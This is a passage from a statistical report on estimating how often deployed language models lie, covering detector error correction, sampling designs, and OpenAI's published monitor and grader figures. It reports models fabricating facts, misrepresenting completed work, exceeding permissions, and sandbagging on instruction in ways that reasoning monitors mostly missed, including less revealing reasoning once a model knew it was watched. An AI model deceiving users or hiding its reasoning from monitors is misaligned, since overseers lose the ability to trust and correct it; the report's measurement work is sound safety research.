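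This protection holds only while the labels are current. Suppose the model starts lying in 10% of its responses while the detector's error rates stay the same. An analyst who applies the old shares of lies among flagged and unflagged responses to the new flag rate would estimate 3.0%. Lee and colleagues include this weighting among the methods that fail when the share of positives differs between the labelled data and the test data. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer in this case. An analyst who labels separate samples of flagged and unflagged responses therefore needs new labels whenever the rate of lying might have changed.

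### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes an analyst already has labels for a simple random sample and wants to use the detector's flags on the rest of the traffic to improve the estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. For a rate of lying, the formula is

estimate = flag rate in the traffic − (flag rate in the labelled sample − share of lies in the labelled sample)

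The part in brackets measures how far the flag rate exceeds the lie rate in the labelled sample. If the detector flags 70 of 2,500 labelled responses (2.8%) and 25 of the 2,500 are lies (1.0%), the difference is 1.8 percentage points. Subtracting it from the traffic's flag rate of 2.78% gives an estimated lie rate of 0.98%. This is the difference estimator that Lee and colleagues compared with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to survey sampling and extend it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients.

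The basic method requires the labelled responses to come from the same distribution as the traffic, which they didn't in Lee and colleagues' simulation. A random sample of the traffic meets this requirement by design. The detector's errors then don't bias the estimate, even if the detector is worse than chance.

They do matter for precision. With n unlabelled responses and m labelled ones, the half-width is

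1.96 × √(variance of (flag − lie) / m + variance of flags / n)

where "flag" and "lie" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their difference is zero when the detector is right and 1 or −1 when it is wrong. In the running example, the detector is wrong on 2.18% of responses, although only 1% are lies. The difference therefore varies more than the labels themselves do, and the method gives a half-width of 0.58 points, compared with 0.39 for the labels alone. When lying is rare, this method helps only if the detector makes fewer mistakes in total than there are lies. The strict detector is wrong on 0.6% of responses, so it does help, reducing the half-width to 0.31 points.

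*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adding a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the predictions are:

estimate = share of lies in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the traffic − flag rate in the labelled sample)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the detector, and setting λ = 1 gives the original formula. In the running example, the best value is about 0.28, because a flagged response is a lie 29% of the time and an unflagged one 0.2% of the time, so each extra flag raises the expected number of lies by a little over a quarter.

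The next table compares the methods on the running example, using 2,500 labels and 100,000 scanned responses.

| Method | Labels | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,500 random | 0.74 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2,500 random | 0.58 |
| Labels alone | 2,500 random | 0.39 |
| PPI++ | 2,500 random | 0.35 |
| Separate samples | 500 flagged, 2,000 unflagged | 0.22 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the detector's error rates and ignores how many of the labelled responses are lies. Ignoring that number is sensible when the labels come from a benchmark with an artificial share of lies, but it wastes information when the labels come from the deployed traffic.

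PPI++ improves only slightly on the labels alone, and scanning more traffic would help little. Even with unlimited traffic, it reduces the variance by at most the square of the correlation between flags and lies, which is 22% here. The detector is far more useful for choosing what to label than for adjusting the estimate afterwards.

### Comparisons with language-model judges

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for estimating how often an answer is correct or preferred. It proves that, in large samples with randomly chosen labels, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no judgements, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance any standard estimator can achieve from the same labels and verdicts.

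They then ran simulations in which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of 2,000 answers. Intervals from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. With a judge that was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, so the simulations don't cover rare lying, but the variance formulas behind the table above also apply to low rates.

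Chen and colleagues also used between 414 and 494 human votes on each of three match-ups in Chatbot Arena, all involving Claude Opus 4. They treated a random tenth of the votes as labels, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

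Chen and colleagues didn't include an estimate from the human labels alone in this comparison. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 labels would give 90% intervals 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than those from PPI++. So the judges don't seem to have helped here, which isn't surprising, since their sensitivity exceeded their false positive rate by only 0.14 to 0.46.

An analyst comparing two models may want to save labels by measuring the judge's error rates once and using them for both. Fiedler tested this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. One judge's sensitivity exceeded its false positive rate by 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and by 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one case, the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates gave, with high confidence, a negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

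In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ with labels from the models being compared remained fairly stable as the judge's error rates diverged between models. He recommends checking the judge's error rates on each model before sharing them across models, but this check uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

### When lies are very rare

If one response in 10,000 is a lie, a random sample needs about 960,000 labels to estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value. Weighted sampling can reduce this number. The analyst selects suspicious responses for labelling with a higher probability than others, and counts each lie found as 1/a lies, where a is the probability of selecting that response. A simple version is to sample flagged and unflagged responses separately.

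Suppose a million responses contain 100 lies, and 60 of these are among the 1,000 responses with the highest detector scores. The analyst labels all 1,000, plus a random 1% of the others. Each lie found in the 1% sample counts as 100. The estimate is right on average, but 67% of the time the sample contains none of the 40 remaining lies, and the estimate is 60. When it contains one, the estimate is 160. Weighted sampling works well only if the detector gives nearly all lies a high score.

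Researchers with access to a model can also make rare responses more common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, did this with importance sampling. They altered the model's activations to create an "unsafe" version that misbehaves more often, then generated responses from that version. Each response counts in proportion to

(probability that the original model writes it) / (probability that the unsafe version writes it)

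For example, suppose the original model lies once in 10,000 answers to a prompt, while the altered version lies half the time and makes each particular lie 5,000 times as likely. A sample of 500 answers from the altered version contains about 250 lies, each with a weight of 1/5,000. Adding the weights and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no lies 95% of the time.

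Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on harmful answers to 313 dangerous requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most predictable answer, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Importance sampling gave similar probabilities to this repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts on small sets of leading questions.

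The method estimates the rate for one prompt at a time, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. Estimating a rate for deployed traffic therefore still requires a large random sample of prompts. Suppose a model lies 10% of the time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, so its overall rate is 0.01%. A random sample of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of including none of the prompts that elicit lies, however accurately the analyst estimates the rate for each prompt.

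Importance sampling also doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of a model's honest answers and 0.01% of the answers are lies, the method will estimate a rate of about 0.11%. People could replace the judge and label the 500 responses themselves, but this would be impractical for the many thousands that ordinary sampling requires. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

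*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the model's answers. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, and creates variations of them, repeating this until enough answers pass the chosen threshold. If the analyst keeps the top 10% in each of two rounds and 30% of the final answers pass, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The paper applies the method to extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations.

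The prompts come from randomly chosen points in another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common a behaviour is in deployment. The method also needs a score that shows how close an answer is to the threshold. Length is a natural choice, but it is less clear what would make an honest answer "almost a lie".

### When the labellers are wrong

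All of these designs treat the labels as the truth. Suppose labellers recognise every lie but also call 0.5% of honest responses lies. When 1% of responses are lies, the share they report is

0.01 + 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.01495

or about 1.5%. If the model never lied, they would still report 0.5%, however many responses they labelled.

When the analyst samples flagged and unflagged responses separately, almost all of this error comes from the unflagged sample. Among its 2,000 responses, the labellers would find about four real lies and mistake about ten honest responses for lies. In the flagged sample, they would find 144 real lies and mistake about two honest responses for lies. Reviewing the 14 apparent lies in the unflagged sample a second time, more carefully, would therefore remove most of the error with little extra work, unless the second reviewer misjudges the same ambiguous responses.

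Labellers also miss lies. If they recognise only half of them, finding none in 3,000 responses gives an upper limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Fixing this takes more work, because the missed lies are among thousands of responses that the labellers called honest.

Labellers may also miss the same lies as the detector. Suppose a monitor catches 800 of 1,000 lies by reading the model's reasoning, and the labellers rely on that reasoning too. They might then find no lies in the unflagged sample, and the analyst would estimate a rate of 0.8% and wrongly conclude that the monitor catches every lie. The labels are an independent check only if the labellers have evidence that the detector lacks.

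### What would show that the model represented its statement as false?

It is often easier to show that a statement is false than to show that it is a lie. For example, a coding agent might report that all its tests passed when the log it had just processed shows that two failed. The agent had the correct information, but it might have misread the log, in which case the report is an honest mistake.

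A labeller could rerun the model from the same point and ask neutrally how many tests failed. If it consistently answers "two", that is good evidence that it had noticed the failures, though the new question may have drawn its attention to them. The evidence is stronger if the model notes the failures in its reasoning and then decides not to mention them, but the absence of such reasoning doesn't show that the model was honest.

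If there is no log, the labeller can instead ask the model neutral questions repeatedly, as Ren and colleagues did, though this works poorly for statements about a model's own motives.

Besides "lie" and "honest", labellers could use a third category for false statements where the evidence about the model's belief is unclear. Suppose a random sample of 2,500 responses contains 10 well-supported lies and 40 unclear cases. The share of lies in the sample is then between 0.4% and 2.0%, provided the other labels are correct. Sampling error widens the range to about 0.2% to 2.6%. Most of the uncertainty is about what the model believed, which a single figure from the middle of the range would hide. Labelling more responses wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, but investigating the 40 unclear cases more closely might.

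### Two detectors and no trusted labels

Medical researchers sometimes have no test whose results they can treat as the truth. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by using both on the same people, in two populations with different rates of the disease. For lie detection, the analyst would run two detectors on the same responses, in two kinds of traffic with different rates of lying.

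The six unknowns are each detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, and the rate of lying in each population. In each population, the analyst observes how often both detectors flag a response, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. These four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent figures. Two populations provide six, just enough to estimate the six unknowns.

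The equation for responses that both detectors flag is

share flagged by both = Se₁ × Se₂ × π + F₁ × F₂ × (1 − π)

and the others follow the same pattern. As an example, suppose the first detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 2%, and the second has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | 10% lies | 1% lies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 5.69% | 0.66% |
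| Only the first flags | 4.11% | 2.12% |
| Only the second flags | 5.81% | 4.99% |
| Neither flags | 84.39% | 92.23% |

Working backwards from the unrounded figures in the last two columns gives all six unknowns, without anyone labelling a response. (There is also a mirror-image solution in which lies and honest responses swap places, but the analyst can discard it if the detectors do better than chance.)

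The method relies on three assumptions, which are listed in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, where it is applied to cattle. The two populations must have different prevalences, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests must be conditionally independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that conditional independence means that if we already know whether an animal is infected, the result of one test doesn't help us predict the result of the other.

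Two samples of traffic with different rates of lying are probably easy to find, for example reports from coding agents and responses to recipe requests. But these also contain different kinds of lies and honest responses, so a detector is unlikely to have the same error rates on both. Equal error rates are more plausible for two samples of similar traffic, but their rates of lying might be too close for the method to work well.

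Conditional independence is even more doubtful. Tests often break this assumption because they work in similar ways or because all of them miss mild cases, according to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. A study of sheep and goats, *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, rejected the assumption for two of its tests because both measured the same biological process. Two lie detectors could easily share weaknesses too. Both might flag honest fiction or miss lies that the model tells fluently and never mentions in its reasoning.

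In the example above, the two detectors' false flags are independent, so only 0.1% of honest responses are flagged by both. Suppose that figure were 1% instead, with each detector's error rates unchanged. Hui and Walter's method would then estimate the rates of lying at 11.6% and 2.7%, instead of the true 10% and 1%. It would also put the first detector's false positive rate at 0.6% instead of 2%. The analyst would have no warning of these errors, because the method uses all six figures to solve for six unknowns, leaving none to test its assumptions.

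Lies that both detectors miss make the estimate too low instead. If half of the lies look exactly like honest responses to both detectors, the method counts them as honest and estimates half the true rate.

Researchers can add terms for the dependence between tests, as the sheep and goat study did. But adding one term for lies and another for honest responses would bring the unknowns to eight, and there would still be only six figures to estimate them from. The analyst would need more detectors, more populations or outside information about the dependence. More detectors won't help if they all respond to something other than lying. For example, if they all respond to false statements regardless of what the model believes, the method will estimate how often the model says something false, including its sincere errors.

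## What do the published figures show about how often deployed models lie?

OpenAI has published how often its detectors flag responses from several of its reasoning models as lies. These rates come from real conversations or simulations that start from them, so they describe something close to ordinary use, unlike benchmark scores. But OpenAI has published very little about how often the detectors wrongly flag honest responses. Most of the rates can therefore give only an upper limit on how often the models lie, and even that limit depends on how many lies the detectors miss. Comparisons between two models are more informative, provided the detector has the same error rates on both.

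### The monitor in the GPT-5 report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, describes a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and flags deception. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or sensitivity, at 84%.

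A reader might combine these figures directly. Multiplying the flag rate by the precision gives the share of responses that the monitor flags correctly, and dividing by the sensitivity adds the deceptive responses it misses:

π = q × precision / Se

This gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for gpt-5-thinking, very close to the raw flag rates. But the calculation is right only if 81% of the flags in the traffic are correct, and the monitor's precision could be much lower if deception is rarer in the traffic than in the internal dataset.

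OpenAI did not publish the share of deceptive conversations in the dataset. For any assumed share d, the published figures imply a false positive rate of

F = Se × d / (1 − d) × (1 − precision) / precision

The next table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the false positive rate that each assumed share implies.

| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false positive rate | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, gpt-5-thinking |
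|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | −0.1% |
| 20% | 4.9% | −0.2% | −3.6% |
| 50% | 19.7% | −23% | −27% |

If the dataset contained 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 honest conversations, the monitor would catch 840 of the deceptive ones and, at 81% precision, would also flag 197 of the honest ones. At that false positive rate, it would flag about a fifth of honest traffic. It flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, so these error rates can't have carried over from the dataset to the traffic.

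The false positive rate can be the same on the dataset and on ordinary conversations only if at most about 9.6% of the dataset was deceptive. That is possible, but validation sets for rare behaviours usually contain a much larger share of deceptive examples, and often some honest examples that are hard to judge. It seems more likely that the monitor's false positive rate was lower on ordinary conversations.

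The monitor's precision also can't be 81% on both models if its false positive rate is the same on both. With a false positive rate of 1%, about 80% of the flags on o3 would be correct, but only 53% of those on gpt-5-thinking, because gpt-5-thinking deceives less often. For the precision to be 81% on both, the monitor would have to flag 0.96% of o3's honest responses and 0.41% of gpt-5-thinking's.

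If we accept the monitor's sensitivity of 84% and treat its false positive rate as unknown, gpt-5-thinking's rate of deception is between zero and 2.5%, and o3's is between zero and 5.7%. OpenAI could have raised the lower limits by checking a random sample of the flagged responses. If 81% of those flags had been correct, at least 1.7% of gpt-5-thinking's responses would have been deceptive, however much deception the monitor missed.

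### Did GPT-5 deceive less often than o3?

If the monitor has the same error rates on both models, o3's deception rate is 3.2 percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking's when the false positive rate is zero, and 3.3 points higher when it is 2.1%, the highest value consistent with gpt-5-thinking's flag rate. The ratio of the two deception rates is much less certain. o3 deceives 2.3 times as often as gpt-5-thinking if there are no false positives, 3.5 times as often if the false positive rate is 1%, and 28 times as often if it is 2%. The ratio grows without limit as the false positive rate approaches 2.1%. gpt-5-thinking's flag rate is 56% lower than o3's, so if the error rates are equal, its deception rate is at least 56% lower.

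The assumption could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This may have removed the most obvious deceptions and left ones that the monitor catches less often. But the monitor's sensitivity would have to fall a long way to account for the whole improvement. If the monitor raised no false flags and caught 84% of o3's deceptions, it would have to catch only 37% of gpt-5-thinking's for the two models to deceive equally often.

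Later evidence makes such a large drop less likely. In April 2026, OpenAI added results from tests in which a monitor tries to infer what a model did from its reasoning. On average, the monitor could infer more from GPT-5's reasoning than from o3's. The other explanation that involves no change in behaviour is a false positive rate nearly three percentage points higher on o3, which would mean that more than half of the flags on o3 were wrong. It is therefore reasonable to believe that gpt-5-thinking deceived users less often than o3, even though neither model's rate is known.

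OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took, which isn't quite the same as lying. A model that misreads a log and then reports the wrong result has misrepresented its actions, though it believes what it reports. One of the monitor's categories covers cases where the model decides not to cite sources although its instructions require it to, and leaving out a citation isn't a false statement. This was the only category in which gpt-5-thinking did worse than o3, and OpenAI noted that in many of the cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

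The figures also cover only the models that write out their reasoning, so the 2.1% is not a rate for GPT-5 as a whole. A faster model without such reasoning, gpt-5-main, answered most questions in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI said that such models may also deceive users, but that this is much harder to study without readable reasoning.

### Flag rates for GPT-5.4

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gave more detailed rates in 2026. To forecast how often a new model would misbehave before releasing it, the researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last response, and had the new model write a replacement. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's actual conversations.

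For GPT-5.4, they graded about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The table shows the seven categories that involve misrepresentation, in flags per 100,000 responses. The last column gives the lowest rate for GPT-5.4 compatible with the figures if the grader has the same false positive rate on both models.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Lowest rate for GPT-5.4 |
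|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 55 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 142 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 24 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 0 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0 |

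The seven rates for GPT-5.4 add up to 1.11%. One response can belong to several categories, so the share of responses with at least one of these flags is between 0.32% and 1.11%.

"Fabricated facts" comes closest to lying, because the grader flags a response for it when the model presents information as true although its reasoning indicates that the information is false. The other categories match lying less closely. "Lying about tools" includes misstating what a tool returned, which a model might do by mistake. A model may claim to have finished a task because it wrongly believes that it has. A model that conceals uncertainty can mislead a user without saying anything it believes is false.

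Williams and colleagues describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and don't report error rates. At these low flag rates, even a very good grader could produce all of the flags by mistake. A grader that wrongly flagged one honest response in 484 would report 206.8 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 responses, even if the model never lied about them. To show that false flags make up no more than a tenth of that figure, OpenAI would need to run the grader on about 14,500 responses labelled honest and get no false flags.

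The increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is stronger evidence. The grader flagged 65.0 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 for lying about tools, and 206.8 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. If its false positive rate is the same on both models, that rate can't be higher than GPT-5.2's flag rate of 65.0. At least 142 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses would then be real cases, and more if the grader misses some. Sampling error could lower this minimum to about 126, assuming that the GPT-5.2 figure comes from about 200,000 responses.

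This argument gives much lower minimums for the other common categories. The two models have almost the same flag rates for misrepresenting work completion, so false flags could account for nearly all of them. The minimum for fabricated facts is 55 per 100,000, and sampling error could lower it to about 28. That minimum also depends on GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the researchers first registered as 74 per 100,000 because of a transcription error and later corrected. The uncorrected figure would have given a minimum of 248 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

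### Could the grader have made more mistakes on GPT-5.4?

The minimum of 142 depends on a constant false positive rate, which could change for ordinary reasons. If GPT-5.4 uses tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, it also makes three times as many honest statements about tools that the grader could misjudge. The false positive rate over all responses could then rise from 65 to nearly 200 per 100,000, even if the grader judges each statement as accurately as before.

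The simulation is evidence against one version of this explanation, that users began asking for tasks that need more tools. When Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, the grader flagged 198.2 responses per 100,000 for lying about tools, almost as many as after GPT-5.4's release. The increase therefore seems to come from how GPT-5.4 responds to the same kinds of request, unless faults in the simulated environment happened to produce an increase of the same size. The grader might still be mistaking an increase in honest tool use for lying.

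The figure of 142 per 100,000 is a plausible minimum, but it rests on an untested assumption. OpenAI could test that assumption by calculating the rate among responses that use tools, or by having people check a few hundred of the flags from each model.

The published figures are also uncertain because flag rates change over time. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category's flag rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation could come from changes to the system prompt. A rate from two weeks in March may not hold for the rest of the year, and the GPT-5.2 figures come from December and January.

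OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a more specific problem with the fabricated facts category. The flag rate appeared to be higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that its procedure for removing personal information was causing false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. For example, the procedure could change a name in the answer but not in the reasoning, and the mismatch would look like a lie to the grader. OpenAI planned to investigate. If the same fault affected the earlier data, some of GPT-5.4's 322.3 flags would also be false positives.

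### Accurate forecasts don't show that the grader is accurate

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the rates graders found after release. Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. For categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. The largest error was for using the browser as a calculator, which was 21 times as common as forecast. The researchers mainly blame differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

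These comparisons test the simulation, but they can't test the grader, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the true rate of some kind of lie is the same in the simulation and after release. Both flag rates are then

F + (Se − F) × π

so they agree whatever the values of F and Se. A perfect grader that finds lies in 0.2% of responses would forecast 200 flags per 100,000 and later count 200. So would a grader that catches half of all lies and wrongly flags 0.15% of honest responses, when the true rate is 0.1%. A grader that never caught a particular kind of lie would forecast zero cases and then confirm its own forecast.

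One experiment did vary what the grader could see. To test whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, the researchers ran the models on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. They graded the responses with and without access to the models' reasoning, and compared both sets of results with the rates in OpenAI's own traffic. The estimates for deception and similar categories were off by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

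This suggests that the flags don't depend entirely on what a model writes in its reasoning. But it only weakly supports the grader's accuracy, because the same model did the grading each time and agreement within a factor of three leaves room for large errors. A better test would compare the grader's flags with the judgments of people who had separate evidence of what the graded model did, such as records of its tool use.

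### The 0.003% threshold

Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations. They found none, which they report as evidence against any new kind occurring in more than about 0.003% of responses. This figure applies only to kinds of misbehaviour outside the list of 20, so it is not a limit on how often the model lies. Several kinds on the list have flag rates far above it.

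The threshold comes from a calculation like the rule of three. The researchers assumed that there were at most ten new kinds to find, and that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. They then calculated how common a kind must be to be almost certain to appear that often. A kind that makes up 0.00286% of responses should appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such kinds, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

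The sampling part of this argument is sound, but the assumption about the audit is hard to check. If the audit detects only one occurrence in ten, and reports a new kind of lie only after ten detections, the threshold rises tenfold, to about 0.03%. If the audit can't detect a certain kind of lie at all, because the reasoning never mentions it and the answer looks ordinary, sampling more conversations won't reveal it.

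The evidence that the audit is sensitive comes from one success. The researchers ran it on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the first model that used the browser as a calculator in this way, and it would have found the behaviour before release. They call this evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. A lie that the model actively conceals could be much harder to find.

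### Monitoring coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about the sensitivity of another monitor, which checks the coding agents its staff use. It looks for misaligned actions in general, including deception, and rates each from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as behaviour a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system.

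OpenAI tested the monitor on 21 real transcripts that its staff had labelled as level 3. The monitor rated each transcript ten times, and 97.6% of the ratings were 3 or higher. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. If real cases occurred in the same proportions as these transcripts, the monitor's overall sensitivity would be about 76%.

The uncertainty is larger than the number of ratings suggests, because rating a transcript ten times doesn't add new transcripts. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, its true sensitivity on such cases could be as low as 87%. The 97.6% may also be too high, because OpenAI's reviewers mostly look at transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4. If the 21 came from those reviews, some version of the monitor had already caught them.

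OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing each labelled transcript's category from the monitor's instructions and running it again. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at 2 or above, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. So if a model develops a new way of misleading people, a count of level 3 flags could miss more than half of cases.

In simulated coding work, the monitor gave a score of 3 to 0.01% of final turns from both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Adjusting for missed cases would raise the rate to about 0.013% at a sensitivity of 76%, and to above 0.02% at the lower sensitivity for unfamiliar behaviour. But a false positive rate of 0.01% would account for every flag, and we can't tell from 84 transcripts of real misbehaviour whether the monitor wrongly flags honest work that often.

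### GPT-6 Astra and less informative reasoning

OpenAI made a similar comparison when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The monitor gave level 3 flags to 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 responses (0.135%) from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Flags at level 1 or 2, which include those for overstating confidence and claiming success too readily, fell from 19.46% of tasks with Sol to 13.62% with Astra.

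The drop from 73 to 34 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it might have occurred because more cases were missed for Astra than for Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that relies on this information could catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour.

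If there were no false flags and both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor's sensitivity to level 3 behaviour would have to be 53% lower on Astra, for example 0.42 instead of 0.90. For the milder flags, it would have to be 30% lower, for example 0.63 instead of 0.90.

A drop of that size seems unlikely for severe actions, which often leave clear evidence in the commands a model runs. The monitor sees those commands as well as the reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system during a security exercise, a monitor with access to everything caught it every time. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught fewer cases once Astra knew about the monitor, partly because Astra wrote less.

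The fall in mild flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour than the smaller fall in severe flags, even though it rests on thousands of flags instead of dozens. Mild flags include overclaiming success, which often leaves no suspicious command behind, so the monitor has to compare what the model wrote for the user with what it seemed to think. Astra's shorter reasoning gives the monitor less to compare.

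OpenAI also tested deliberately wrong answers, which are clearly lies. It instructed Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then removed the instruction from the transcripts and gave them to the first stage of its regular monitor, which caught almost none of the wrong answers from either model. A special monitor that looked for deliberate errors in the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's, even when OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, but under 11% of Astra's.

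The models lied in this experiment because OpenAI told them to, so the results don't show that models give wrong answers on purpose in normal use. But they do show that the monitor's flag rate can't give a useful upper limit on how often models lie this way. The monitor's 97.6% sensitivity on clear cases of harmful action is weak evidence that it would catch a model that picks the wrong option and leaves no trace of the choice.

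### Why the rates can't be lined up

Put side by side, the published rates range from 0.01% to almost 20%.

| Model | What the detector looked for | Traffic | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| o3 | Misrepresented reasoning or actions | Representative user conversations | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Misrepresented reasoning or actions | Representative user conversations | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Fabricated facts | ChatGPT, with exclusions | 0.32% |
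| GPT-5.4 | Any of the seven kinds of misrepresentation | ChatGPT, with exclusions | 0.32–1.11% |
| GPT-5.5 | Misaligned actions, level 3 | Simulated internal coding | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Misaligned actions, level 3 or above | Simulated internal coding | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Misaligned actions, level 3 or above | Simulated internal coding | 0.063% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Misaligned actions, level 1 or 2 | Simulated internal coding | 19.46% |
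| GPT-6 Astra | Misaligned actions, level 1 or 2 | Simulated internal coding | 13.62% |

The deception figure for GPT-5.4 from March 2026 is roughly half the figure for gpt-5-thinking from August 2025, but OpenAI measured them differently. It used one general monitor for gpt-5-thinking and a separate grader for each category for GPT-5.4. A change in the cut-off or the instructions alone could easily cause a difference of that size.

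The conversations differ too. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, programming tools and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. That exclusion could matter a good deal, since a model that can't open a file may falsely claim to have read it.

The coding figures are also hard to compare across reports. Sol's rate of level 3 flags is around ten times GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI didn't measure both in the same way. It increased the number of categories that the monitor tracks from 6 to 11 between the two reports, and drew each report's tasks from a different period. Only comparisons within a report, such as Sol with Astra, use the same tasks and monitor.

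What counts as a response also differs between settings. In ChatGPT it is often a few paragraphs of text, while a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back, which gives it far more opportunities to misstate what it did. A rate of 13.62% per coding task could therefore reflect fewer false statements per action than a rate of 1% per chat response. The level 3 flags are also mostly for problems other than lying. In all four examples that OpenAI published for Astra, the model's main fault was exceeding its permissions, for instance by using a password-like credential without authorisation.

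### Tests designed to provoke deception

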